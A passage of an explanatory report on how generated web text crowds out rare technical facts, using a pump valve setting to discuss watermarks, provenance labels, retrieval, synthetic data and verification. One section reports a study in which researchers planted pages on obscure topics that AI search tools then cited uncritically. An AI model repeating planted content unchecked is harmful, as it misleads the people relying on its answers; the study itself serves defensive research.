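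Still, resampling can make the correct setting more frequent in a niche, which deletion can't. If the detector classified the ten authoritative documents as human, each could appear up to ten times. But if their formal style led it to classify them as probably generated, resampling would almost eliminate them.

### Human authorship and truth

An engineer needs to know whether a page is correct, and even a perfect detector would show only whether it was generated. Filtering with it would remove all 100 generated pages about the pump, including the 40 correct ones, and leave ten statements of 4 bar for a model to learn from. A perfect filter for truth would remove only the 60 wrong pages and leave 50 statements of 4 bar.

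The two filters can also give different results for the same document. Suppose a technician reads "6 bar" in a chatbot's answer and repeats it in a forum post. A detector should keep the post, because a person wrote it. It should flag a manual that an engineer drafted with a model and then verified, although that manual may be the most reliable document about the pump.

A filter that checks whether claims are true needs a reliable source to compare them with. Alber and colleagues, for example, screened medical claims against a database. For the pump, one verified copy of the manual would be enough to identify all 60 wrong pages, whether people or models wrote them.

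## Records of origin and curated collections

Premise 6 also includes the claim that records of origin do not remove the problem. These records, known as provenance, give a text's source, date and author, human or machine. A detector can only estimate authorship from the wording, whereas anyone can see that a dosing pump's manual comes from the manufacturer. In a niche field, a known publisher or an early date can therefore be much better evidence than style. The marks that AI companies now put into generated text are less useful for filtering, because editing weakens them and outsiders can rarely read them.

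### Text from before chatbots

Almost no text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, came from a language model. A developer can keep such text without running a detector if the date comes from an archive or a printed copy, since a website can put any date on its own pages.

This is one reason AI companies buy old books. For *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026), a bookseller hid a tracking device in an anonymous order of around 1,000 books. The shipment went to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said they cut the bindings off books, scan the pages and destroy the originals. Amazon confirmed that it buys books to "develop and improve" its products. Maiberg adds that much of the text in printed books is not readily available online, so the books would be worth buying even if the web contained no generated text.

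*This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'* (Sataua, 2026) describes a request to Dutch booksellers for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021 on subjects that included engineering and medicine. Specialist books from those years are among the last that nobody could have written with a chatbot. The buyer, a company called 2077AI, never said what the books were for. Sataua also reports that court records had already shown that Anthropic bought and scanned millions of books. Anthropic says it does not acquire rare or antiquarian books.

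404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported in July 2026 that the book database ISBNdb was offering to source printed books for AI training. According to a follow-up by 404 Media, ISBNdb then took the offer down, called it a test of market interest and denied ever having bought, scanned or sold a book.

Bulk buying probably misses the documents that matter most in a niche, such as equipment manuals, which seldom have an ISBN (the serial number of a published book). In Maiberg's investigation, as quoted by FlowingData, a bookseller suspects that the buyers are working through the list of ISBNs, because the large orders never included very rare books without one.

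Old text also cannot describe anything new. Suppose seven of the pump's ten authoritative documents date from before November 2022. A developer who keeps only text from before then gets seven statements of 4 bar and none of 6 bar, a better result than most of the filters in the previous section achieved. But if the manufacturer raised the valve's setting to 5 bar in a 2024 redesign, all seven documents are out of date, and nothing in the corpus contradicts them. A drug approved in 2025 or a software version released last month would be missing. The cutoff works well for old machines and local history but badly for software.

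A developer could instead keep everything from before the cutoff and accept newer text only from known publishers. That rule would keep the 2024 manual, but someone would have to draw up the list of publishers.

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a generator builds into its choice of words. Google DeepMind described its system, SynthID-Text, in the 2024 paper *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Such schemes combine a source of random seeds, a rule for choosing tokens and a scoring function.

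1. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token, as usual.
2. A secret key and the last few tokens together produce a seed, a number that looks random but that anyone with the key can recalculate.
3. The seed assigns every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1.
4. The system draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and outputs the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it picks one at random.
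5. To check a text later, a detector recalculates the score of each token and takes the average.

SynthID-Text extends the fourth step to a knockout tournament, which uses more candidate words and scores them anew in every round. The candidates all still come from the model, so the text reads normally.

Unmarked text has an average score of about 0.5, because its writer did not know the scores. In marked text, two different candidates give the winner a score of 1 three times out of four, since both would have to score 0 for it to lose. If both draws produce the same token, there is nothing to choose between. With c as the chance of drawing the same token twice,

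expected score = 1/2 + (1 − c)/4.

When ten words are equally likely, c is 0.1 and the expected score is 0.725. If the model is writing the pump's valve setting and gives "4" a probability of 98% and "6" the other 2%, c is 0.96 and the expected score is 0.51, almost the same as for unmarked text.

The length of text a detector needs therefore depends heavily on the subject. With a false positive rate of 1%, this simple system would catch half of marked texts at about 27 tokens if every word were as free as in the first case, and at about 14,000 tokens if every word were as constrained as the valve setting. Real text lies in between, but a table of settings is near the constrained end. According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind says that SynthID-Text can work on as few as three sentences and becomes more accurate with longer text.

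Editing damages the watermark because each score depends on neighbouring tokens. If a score depends on a token and the four before it, changing a quarter of the tokens at random leaves only 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or 24%, of the scores intact. Translation replaces every token and would normally destroy the watermark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's watermark catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after a quarter of the words change.

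A big advantage of watermarks over the detectors in the previous section is that a formal style should not make a human-written manual look generated, because the scores are random to anyone without the key. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly remove, on average, 0.1 of the pump's ten documents.

The table applies OpenAI's detection rates to the 100 generated pages about the pump, 60 of which give the false setting. It treats each page as a 200-token passage and assumes that the filter keeps all ten authoritative documents.

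| Generated pages with a watermark | Caught | Statements of 4 bar | Statements of 6 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, unedited | 80% | 18 | 12 |
| Half, unedited | 80% of those | 34 | 36 |
| All, with a quarter of the words changed | 17% | 43 | 50 |

The filter corrects the majority only if most of the pages carry a watermark and few people have edited them. Neither condition is likely to hold at the moment. Google DeepMind (2024) added the watermark to text from the Gemini app and website, and OpenAI began its phased introduction in October 2026. However, customers who use OpenAI's API can choose whether to include a watermark, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out.

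Outsiders also need access to a detector. The public SynthID detector that Google released worldwide in October 2026 is for images and videos, according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026). In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI says access to its text detector will start with researchers. Each company could presumably filter out its own marked text, but a corpus builder elsewhere cannot yet filter out marked text from all of them.

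### Signed records

Unlike a watermark, which identifies machine text, a signed credential can support a claim that a person wrote a document. The main standard for these credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The publisher's software calculates a short digital fingerprint of a file, attaches statements about who made it, when and with what tools, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that neither the file nor the statements have changed.

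A valid signature on a pump manual would show that the manufacturer issued this exact text. It would not show that a stated pressure of 4 bar is correct. Nor would it rule out that a model helped write the manual, unless the manufacturer says none did and can be trusted. In a sparse domain, though, knowing the issuer is often enough, because readers can judge whether a manufacturer knows its own pump without analyzing the manual's writing style.

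Such records are hard to preserve with plain text. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and corpus builders routinely strip out menus, line breaks and formatting, so they would have to check the signature on the original file and store the result with the extracted text. A paragraph copied into a forum post usually loses its record. These records are currently used mostly for other media. TechRadar reported in August 2026 that Google attaches C2PA metadata to images and other media from Gemini. A missing credential doesn't show where a text came from, since hardly any existing manual has one. However, a manufacturer could sign its old manuals today, and signing ten of them would not take long.

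### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, so that a machine can identify it. Under the Act as adopted, this duty starts on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed giving systems already on the market some extra months. OpenAI presents its watermark as a response to this duty and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The article exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user wrote. It doesn't require websites to preserve a mark, or developers to remove marked text from a corpus.

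China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require both a visible label for readers and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A crawler that extracts only the text loses the hidden label. The visible one may survive as an ordinary sentence that corpus builders can search for. But users can ask a provider for output without it, and people who republish the text can delete it.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including whether they used synthetic data. An engineer cannot learn from such a summary which pages on dosing pumps went into a model, and a developer cannot disclose contamination that it has not noticed. A separate state law, the AI Transparency Act, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, but not in text.

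All these rules apply only to new text, but Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of crawlable pages already contained generated or AI-edited text before OpenAI's watermark existed. Most of the pages that could mislead the next model about a pump were probably written without a mark, and later laws will not add one to them.

### Telling a model where its text came from

A developer can label the start of each document, instead of deleting doubtful pages, so that the model can learn which sources are worth remembering. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li found that junk text cut the useful knowledge a model stored by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures per fact. Putting one special token in front of every useful document reduced the loss to a factor of two. With the token and 300 exposures, the model stored as much as it had with 100 exposures and no junk.

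The model had to learn from training alone that facts after the token came up again, whereas the people in the junk biographies appeared less than once each on average. Repetition also mattered in another test, where junk that described the same 1,000 people over and over did no harm, even without a label. By that logic, a million generated retellings of a well-known fact should harm a model less than a million pages of obscure part numbers.

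The pump is a harder case because its setting appears ten times, not 100, and because some of the generated pages contradict it, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's junk data was about other people.

#### Web addresses as labels

Later work used web addresses, which crawled pages already have, as labels. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens and put the site's domain name before each document. For the last 10% of training they left the names out so the model would also work without them. Its average score on ten benchmarks was 56.7%, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match it.

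This saving may matter little for rare facts. The gain was only 0.2 points on MMLU, the benchmark in the set that depends most on academic knowledge. None of the ten tests covers anything as obscure as the pump.

Gao and colleagues found that replacing the domain names with meaningless codes also worked, and they conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A small manufacturer's site may have only a dozen pages, so its label would group few documents. *Beyond the pale* (2026) ran into a similar limit in trying to trace extremist documents in Dolma. The documents all came from different domains, and most of the openly extremist sites had supplied just one each, so statistics by domain were of little use for screening. A shared label such as "manufacturer's manual" would pool thousands of small sites and be closer to Allen-Zhu and Li's single token, but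 someone would have to assign it correctly.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up training, while coarse quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then tried finer labels on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a detailed quality score, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, the same saving as with web addresses. A score rounded to one of three levels didn't help, and combining the detailed score with the address gave no lasting advantage over either alone.

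This seems to contradict the success of a single token in the junk experiment, but the data probably explains much of the difference. Fan and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a corpus from which a classifier had already removed the less educational pages, so a coarse score could do little to separate the pages that remained. They also measured benchmark results, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li measured stored facts. Nobody appears to have tested whether a plain label for "human" or "generated" helps a model retain rare facts from an unfiltered crawl.

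#### When labels do harm

Training with labels can make a model worse at continuing short prompts. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences from artificial grammars, with labels that showed which grammar had produced each sequence. They then tested the models on continuing sequences without labels. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical result 81% of the time, compared with 7% and 0% for models trained with three and five levels of labels. Given 25 symbols, the models trained with labels did slightly better than the one trained without.

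The explanation is that a model that always receives a label has less need to infer the source from the text. In these experiments, half of the training sequences had no label, but the damage still occurred. An engineer's question about a valve is short, but it names the pump, which gives more of a clue than five symbols do. Gao and colleagues saw a related problem before they added the final phase without labels. A model trained only on labelled text scored 28.8% on one set of science questions, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary model.

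A user can also supply the label. Gao and colleagues' model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the name of a trivia website was placed before them, compared with 53.6% when the name was that of an anonymous message board. Invented websites with suitable names also helped. So the label affects how a model answers but doesn't guarantee that the answer came from a particular source. An engineer who typed the manufacturer's web address before a question might get a wrong number in an answer written in the style of the manual.

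False labels are a related danger. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) reports tests that swapped the "high" and "low" reliability labels on pieces of evidence without changing the text. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models' confidence and their decisions to search further responded to the labels as a sign of reliability. Those labels were in the prompt, but false labels in training data could mislead a model in the same way. When an old equipment site switches to generated articles, its domain keeps the reputation that the earlier guides earned. A label giving both the domain and the crawl date would at least let a model tell the two periods apart.

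Labelling has moved beyond small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model, was trained on documents that were each preceded by labels for content type, language, domain and source. Labels might eventually help people check answers too. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a model that learns to name the dataset behind each response. The task was fairly easy, since a separate one-billion-parameter classifier, trained without such labels, identified the correct test dataset about 98% of the time on average. Identifying which of ten similar pump manuals an answer came from would be far harder.

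### Open collections and what they cover

Some collections document the origin of everything in them. The Common Pile, released in 2025, contains eight terabytes of public-domain or openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, government documents, code and books. According to the Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections*, Institutional Books 1.0 has 242 billion tokens from library books, whose public-domain status its makers checked against the records of HathiTrust, a shared digital library. About half of the text is not in English, including a substantial amount of Latin and Ancient Greek.

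These collections are selected by copyright status, so they cover technical niches poorly. Public-domain books are mostly old. Patents describe how a relief valve works but seldom give the setting a company later chose for a particular product. Manufacturers usually keep the copyright in their manuals, and standards bodies sell their standards, so both are largely missing. Coverage is better for subjects on which governments publish technical documents.

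Small, well-chosen sources can still add a great deal. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a corpus of 1.25 billion words in Pashto, a language with relatively little text online. Its 16,867 digitised books and government reports make up 0.6% of the documents but contribute 35% of the vocabulary, or 2.2 million distinct words found nowhere else in the corpus. Some of these are probably scanning errors counted as new words. The evidence for Wikipedia's value doesn't rely on counting words. Wikipedia supplies only 0.7% of the documents, yet leaving it out cut a model's score for recognising names from roughly 20% to 10.3%.

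Neither test concerned a technical fact. Ten documents about the pump may still be too few for a model to learn from, but they would be available, with a known source, to a developer who wanted to repeat them in a later stage of training. The manufacturer could make that possible by releasing its manuals under an open licence.

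## Whether search and deliberate generation can make up for sparse text

A model that never learned the dosing pump's valve setting in training may still get it right by looking it up with a search engine. A developer who has the ten authoritative documents can also use a model to write many more pages from them, until the setting is common enough to learn. Both remedies work well in experiments that start from a known set of good documents, but they are much less reliable when the documents come from the open web.

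### What search adds for a rare fact

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for passages that match a question and adds the best ones to the model's prompt. The model can then use a fact that appears only once in the collection, provided the program finds it. This is why Kandpal and colleagues expected retrieval to help more than larger models would.

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) measured how much access to the source text helped models answer 4,609 multiple-choice questions about 265 little-known articles and short books. Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, answered 39.5% correctly from memory and 60.4% with retrieval. GPT-4 improved from 51.3% to 86.1% when it received the whole relevant text.

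The search used with Llama returned a passage from the right text among its top eight results for 99.6% of the questions, so many of the remaining errors came from picking the wrong passage of that text or misunderstanding it. Questions about what an author thinks are also harder than a question about a valve setting. A current model with the right page of the manual in its prompt would probably almost always answer "4 bar".

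But that collection contained only the relevant books. A chatbot usually searches the whole web, where the pump's manual competes with 100 generated pages.

### What AI search engines cite

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) sent 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted text from 19,154 of these, and the detector Pangram classified about 16% of those as generated.

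They treat this figure as a lower bound because Pangram missed 31% of the articles when they tested it on 105 from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same share of generated pages among the citations and wrongly flagged almost no human-written ones, the true figure would be about 23%. Survey estimates of the share of all English pages that are generated or AI-edited range from a tenth to a third, so these search engines don't clearly avoid or favour generated pages.

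The share varied from 7.3% of ChatGPT's sources to 27.8% of Copilot's. It was highest for health questions, at 16.3%, compared with 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. (The paper's introduction names the environment as the highest, but that topic had only the largest number of generated sources.)

Most of the generated sources were on rarely cited sites. The 25 most cited domains supplied 24% of all citations but only 3% of the generated sources. This is a bad sign for niche subjects, where the answer is seldom on Wikipedia or a large government site. But none of the questions were about industrial equipment, and the count leaves out PDFs, the format of many manuals.

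Druck and Smith (2026) report a much higher figure for ChatGPT in *RAG Collapse*. They classified 42.7% of the pages it cited in June 2026 as generated, up from 38.9% in January. Both work for Graphite, the marketing agency that also surveyed online articles. Most of their questions were about finding the best product, restaurant or similar, where marketing copy is most common, and they counted pages their detector labelled as mixed as generated. For their other questions, the June figure was 27.5%. Maintenance questions may be closer to the how-to queries that He and colleagues tried on Bing. About two-thirds of those queries returned a mostly generated site.

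### Whether rankings favour generated text

A keyword search scores a page by how many of the query's words it contains, giving rare words more weight. A neural retriever converts the question and each page into lists of numbers and ranks the pages by how closely their numbers match the question's. Studies since 2024 have found that neural retrievers often rank generated passages above human ones with the same meaning.

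Retrievers' preference for generated text seems to depend on how developers train them. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with generated versions. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages that people had marked as relevant to a query leaned towards generated text on every dataset, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The other eight had mixed preferences, but three of them shifted towards generated text when the researchers trained those three on relevance labels.

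Their explanation is that the passages people mark as relevant are, on average, easier for a language model to predict than other passages. Generated text is also easy to predict, so a retriever that learns to treat predictability as a sign of relevance will favour it. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) also links the preference to predictability. The correlation between predictability and a passage's score was at most 0.033, so predictability is probably only part of the cause. Huang and colleagues reduced the preference by choosing training examples that balanced such features, and by removing the corresponding part of the retriever's numerical representations of text after training.

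The preference for generated text could grow as retrievers are trained on newer web text. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), a retriever trained on human-written passages strongly favoured human text, but the same retriever trained on generated versions of those passages favoured generated text. According to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), keyword search has no such consistent preference, which may help an engineer who types an exact model number.

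Keyword search still lets through generated pages written to rank well. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added 20 generated articles to each set. A model wrote each article by combining some of the original pages and adding search keywords. When the generated articles made up 67% of the pages, they took about 80% of the top ten places, whether keyword search or a language model did the ranking.

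But the final answers stayed close to 70% accurate. Of the generated articles, 67% were correct, compared with 52% of the original pages, probably because each article drew on several of those pages.

In a second test, a model wrote articles without the original pages and then replaced true details with plausible false ones. These articles took between 14% and 24% of the top ten places under keyword ranking, while the language model excluded nearly all of them. The questions were on general subjects, so the language model may have known enough to recognise many of the false statements, but it could hardly recognise a false valve setting if it had never learned the correct one.

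### When there are few good pages

In a niche, search has one big advantage over training, because a single good page near the top of the results can be enough. But if only a few good pages exist, the search can easily miss them all. Suppose each authoritative page has an independent 5% chance of appearing in the results. The chance that at least one appears is then 99% with 100 such pages, 40% with ten, and 5% with one.

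Ranking can reduce these chances further. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, the ratio of generated to original pages was about twice as high in the top ten as in the whole pool. There are ten generated pages about the pump for every authoritative one. If ranking doubled that ratio, about 95% of the top results would be generated, and a typical top ten would have at best an even chance of including an authoritative page.

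A data void is a search topic with little or no reliable content. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case by inventing harmless claims on 56 obscure topics and publishing one page about each. When they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics, 31% of the responses used, cited or listed the page. Only 26.8% of the content the models used or cited came with a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

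They planted these pages deliberately, but an accidental page about an obscure pump can fill the same gap. A person looking at a list of search results might notice that they all come from unfamiliar blogs, but this is much harder to see in a chatbot's written answer. *The SMeL Test* found that models don't reliably put trustworthy sources first either.

Data voids may be rare in everyday searches. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of sampled queries returned a page of results with low average quality. That average is based on ratings of websites, though, so a page of ten respectable sites would pass even if none of them gave the pump's setting.

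#### When a model finds its own answers

Someone may also publish a model's answer, and the model may then find it in a later search. Druck and Smith simulated this by repeatedly turning a model's answers into articles and using them as sources for its next answers. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. In one set of 101 questions, replacing one source with such an article raised the share of questions with uniform answers from 3% to 23%. The models cited their own articles more often than the number of those articles would suggest, even after the researchers allowed for quality.

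The simulations added no new human pages and left out questions with one correct answer, such as the valve setting. They are more relevant to questions with several correct answers, such as which pumps can handle a hot acid, where an unusual but suitable pump could disappear from the answers. In one run, the game Half-Life was in every list of the best video games at the start and in none of them by the tenth round.

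A company can avoid most of these problems by limiting the search to documents it trusts, such as the ten about the pump. This doesn't help an engineer whose chatbot searches the open web or doesn't search at all. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, 8.8% of responses had no citations. What a model learned in training therefore still matters.

### Making each fact more frequent

Gu and colleagues found in experiments that a model learns almost nothing about a fact that appears below a certain frequency in its training text. They tested two remedies, both of which make individual facts more frequent without giving their subject a larger share of the text.

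One way to make up for sparse text is to train on fewer facts. A model with 410 million parameters had learned almost nothing from 1.28 million invented biographies mixed with web text. The researchers then kept a random quarter of the biographies and repeated them to fill the same share of the text. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 23.5%, which suggests the model had learned nearly everything about the people who remained. Keeping 56% of the biographies raised accuracy to 39.8%, but at 62.5% each biography appeared too rarely, and accuracy fell back to almost zero.

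A manufacturer could use this method to teach a model about its current products while leaving out discontinued ones. The model would then learn nothing about the old pumps, whose owners may have the most trouble finding a manual.

The second remedy is to add a very short version of each fact. For 275,000 people with Wikipedia biographies, the researchers wrote lines containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. They held the biographies' total share of the training text at 10%. When the short lines were equal in length to 10% of the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, it learned 20 times as many.

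A similar line for the pump might be "Relief valve: 4 bar". Rules like Dolma's would delete it, so a developer would have to add it after filtering. As in the threshold experiments, the models were small and no text contradicted the facts.

### Expanding a small library

Yang and colleagues used generated text on a much larger scale. They started with 265 articles and books containing 1.3 million tokens, which is tiny for a training corpus, and expanded them in two steps to 455 million tokens, 350 times as many.

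1. GPT-4 reads a text and lists the important people, places, objects and ideas in it.
2. For many pairs and groups of three from the list, GPT-4 rereads the text and writes about how they are related in it.

They then trained Llama 3 8B further on the new corpus, with some ordinary web text mixed in to limit forgetting. Its accuracy without access to the books rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. This gain was about 80% of the gain from retrieval, and combining the two methods gave the highest accuracy, 62.6%. The trained model also beat GPT-4's score from memory, so it had not simply copied what GPT-4 already knew.

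Training directly on the original books made Llama slightly worse. Repeated paraphrases helped much less than text about relationships, and the researchers stopped producing them at 38 million tokens. The researchers suggest that a language model needs to see a fact in many different connections, and that paraphrases are too similar. In their mathematical model, the method rearranges the information in the source so that a language model can learn it more easily. Accuracy eventually levels off because generated text can only add what follows from the source, so expanding the ten documents would not supply the pump's setting if none of them gave it.

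If the same process produced 350 statements of the setting for each of the ten documents, the corpus would contain about 3,500 new statements of 4 bar, the correct setting, and still only 60 of 6 bar. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 4 bar would appear about 0.6 times per billion tokens. By a rough extrapolation from the power law in Gu and colleagues' experiments, deliberate generation might therefore reduce the model size needed to learn the correct setting from 100 to 300 billion parameters to one to two billion.

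Developers can also do this in a later training stage, where the pump's documents aren't outnumbered by text from the whole web. Training on the 265 books took about 41 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, according to *Continually self-improving AI*.

The method would spread a false statement as efficiently as a true one. Yang and colleagues checked part of the generated text for a few books and found no factual errors, but they warn that GPT-4 might invent more when writing about difficult material such as a research paper. An engineer's table of settings for different liquids and temperatures may be similarly difficult.

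### Which generated text helps in pretraining

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to three billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and generated text. One kind of generated text was web pages that a model had rewritten in a clear encyclopedic style or as questions and answers. The other was textbook chapters that a model had written on topics taken from web pages.

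With large amounts of training data, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same average prediction error five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten pages alone were no faster than web text, and textbooks alone were notably worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks eventually beat plain web text, but one with two-thirds did not.

The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small training runs and higher in larger ones. A generator with eight billion parameters produced more useful text than one with three billion, but one with 70 billion brought no further improvement.

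The 30% applies to the whole corpus and doesn't limit how much of the text in a niche should be generated. After a 350-fold expansion, nearly all the text about the pump would be generated, but that text would still be less than a millionth of a corpus like Olmo 3's.

The results favour rewriting an existing text over writing a new one from a topic, which fits the idea that a generator needs a good source. But the two kinds of text also differed in style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a source. The web text was also unfiltered, so some of the benefit may come from tidying up bad pages. Kang and colleagues measured average error on general English and did not test specialised tasks. A rewritten manual could score well on that measure even if it left out the lower setting for hot liquids.

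### Checking what a model writes

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that developers can keep improving models with synthesized data if they verify the data. In the simplest form, a model writes many texts and a verifier (a person, a program or another model) selects which to keep.

Let p be the share of generated pages that are correct, a the share of correct pages that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong pages that it accepts. The share of accepted pages that are correct is

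pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

For the pump, p is 40%. The acceptance rates in the table are invented.

| Verifier | Correct pages accepted | Wrong pages accepted | Correct share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Weak | 70% | 30% | 61% |
| Good | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| Believes the setting is 6 bar | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| Has the manual | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Even a weak verifier helps, as long as it accepts correct pages more often than wrong ones. A verifier that shares the generator's error makes matters worse. This is a danger when one model checks another, because models often make the same mistakes.

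Some subjects have checks that don't rely on anyone's memory. A developer can run generated code and discard whatever fails its tests, and a proof checker such as Lean rejects a formal proof if any step is invalid. These checks have limits, since tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and a valid proof may prove something slightly different from what its author intended. They are still far stronger than a second opinion from a model. The only comparable check for a valve setting is to test it on a real pump, so otherwise someone has to compare the generated text with the manual.

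#### A thousand Welsh biographies

Expert review is slow, but a project at the National Library of Wales suggests that it can be practical for a small subject. The project produced about 1,000 Welsh Wikipedia biographies of people in film, television and music (Evans, 2026, *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language*). The Welsh edition had 29 active editors in the previous month, compared with nearly 39,000 for the English edition.

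The project took dates, birthplaces and lists of films directly from Wikidata, an open database, so the model could not introduce errors into them. ChatGPT only summarised the English article about each person in 100 to 150 words and translated the summary into Welsh. The Welsh improved greatly when ChatGPT summarised and translated in separate steps.

Evans proofread every summary. Almost all needed small corrections, mostly to the language. For example, ChatGPT often translated "silent films" as "quiet films". Evans found no invented facts and a very small number of factual errors, which seemed to come from misreading the English text. Welsh editors then reviewed sample articles, found more problems and agreed to the full set before the library published it.

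Even with all this checking, the work took a fraction of the time needed to write the articles from scratch. This is Evans's own assessment, made without a count of the errors or a second reviewer for every article. The Welsh project had reliable sources for its facts and someone who could read the result, whereas the Greenlandic edition had hardly any speakers to correct machine translations. A pump manufacturer could follow the same plan as the Welsh project by copying the settings from a database, letting a model write the explanations and having an engineer check each page.

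### Why generated pages need a label

Even correct generated pages can cause trouble later if nobody can tell where they came from. If a model writes 350 pages from one manual, a misprint in the manual would appear in every page. Without labels, a developer might count the pages as 350 independent confirmations of the same claim. Another developer, using a detector to filter out generated text, might delete them all even if an engineer had checked them.

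Labels matter most when a fact changes. Suppose the manufacturer redesigns the pump and raises the setting from 4 to 5 bar. It can easily issue a new manual, but the 3,500 generated statements of the old value will still outnumber the new one. If each page names the manual and version it came from, a developer can find the outdated pages and replace them or restrict them to the older pump. Copies on other websites may lose their labels, so it is safer to keep text meant only for training off the public web.

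Generated text is therefore most likely to help a niche when a model writes it from an authoritative source, someone checks it against that source, and a label records both steps. The 100 generated pages in the pump example meet none of these conditions, and more pages like them would make the problem worse. The same model could have written 100 correct pages if it had been given the manual.

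## Which technical domains are most exposed

The dosing pump is an example of many subjects, but some are at greater risk than others. Researchers have good measurements for software packages and scholarly references, because anyone can check whether a package or paper exists. For herbal remedies, repairs or a town's building rules, we mostly have to infer the exposure.

### What raises exposure

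Jarvis and colleagues argue that generated text overwhelms small bodies of real text before large ones. Their paper is a position paper from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, so it doesn't measure how quickly this happens, and applying it to technical subjects is an inference. But one mechanism they describe applies easily to those subjects. Real text is expensive to collect, so a community without money may fill the gaps with generated text and contaminate its own data. For example, a pump maker that can't afford a technical writer might fill gaps in its help pages with generated text.

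Six factors raise a subject's exposure. Most of them change a term in the earlier condition for a false value to appear more often than the correct one, (e(1 + t) − 1)G > A. Here A is the number of authoritative documents, G is the number of generated pages, e is the share of generated pages that are wrong, and t is the share of those wrong pages that give the same false value.

A is small in domains with few authoritative documents, and paywalls shrink it further because crawlers can't read the documents behind them. In the pump example, where 60% of generated pages share one error and there are ten authoritative documents, it takes 51 generated pages for the false value to appear more often than the correct one. If eight of the ten documents are behind a paywall, it takes only 11. A falling supply of new human text also stops A from growing, which matters most for new products because no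 older text describes them.

A commercial reason to publish raises G. Where errors are hard to test for, e stays high because nobody notices the wrong pages. Domains are also more exposed when no institution maintains a reference, because nobody is responsible for correcting the record, as happened with some small-language Wikipedias.

These factors partly offset each other, because an obscure subject has few good documents but also few readers to earn money from. Suppose, with invented figures, that advertising pays $5 per 1,000 views and a generated page costs five cents. Pages about a pump that 300 people look up in a year would earn $1.50, enough to pay for 30 pages, while pages about a household appliance that 300,000 people look up would earn $1,500, enough for 30,000. A year's advertising alone would not pay for the 51 pages that put the false value ahead for the pump, though a parts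 dealer might generate pages for other reasons.

The worst combination is therefore many readers and few experts who publish.

### Software

Most programs rely on packages, bundles of ready-made code that developers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked the package names against the registries. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and open models 21.7%. Together, the models invented 205,474 different names.

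To test whether these errors were random or repeatable, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% in none.

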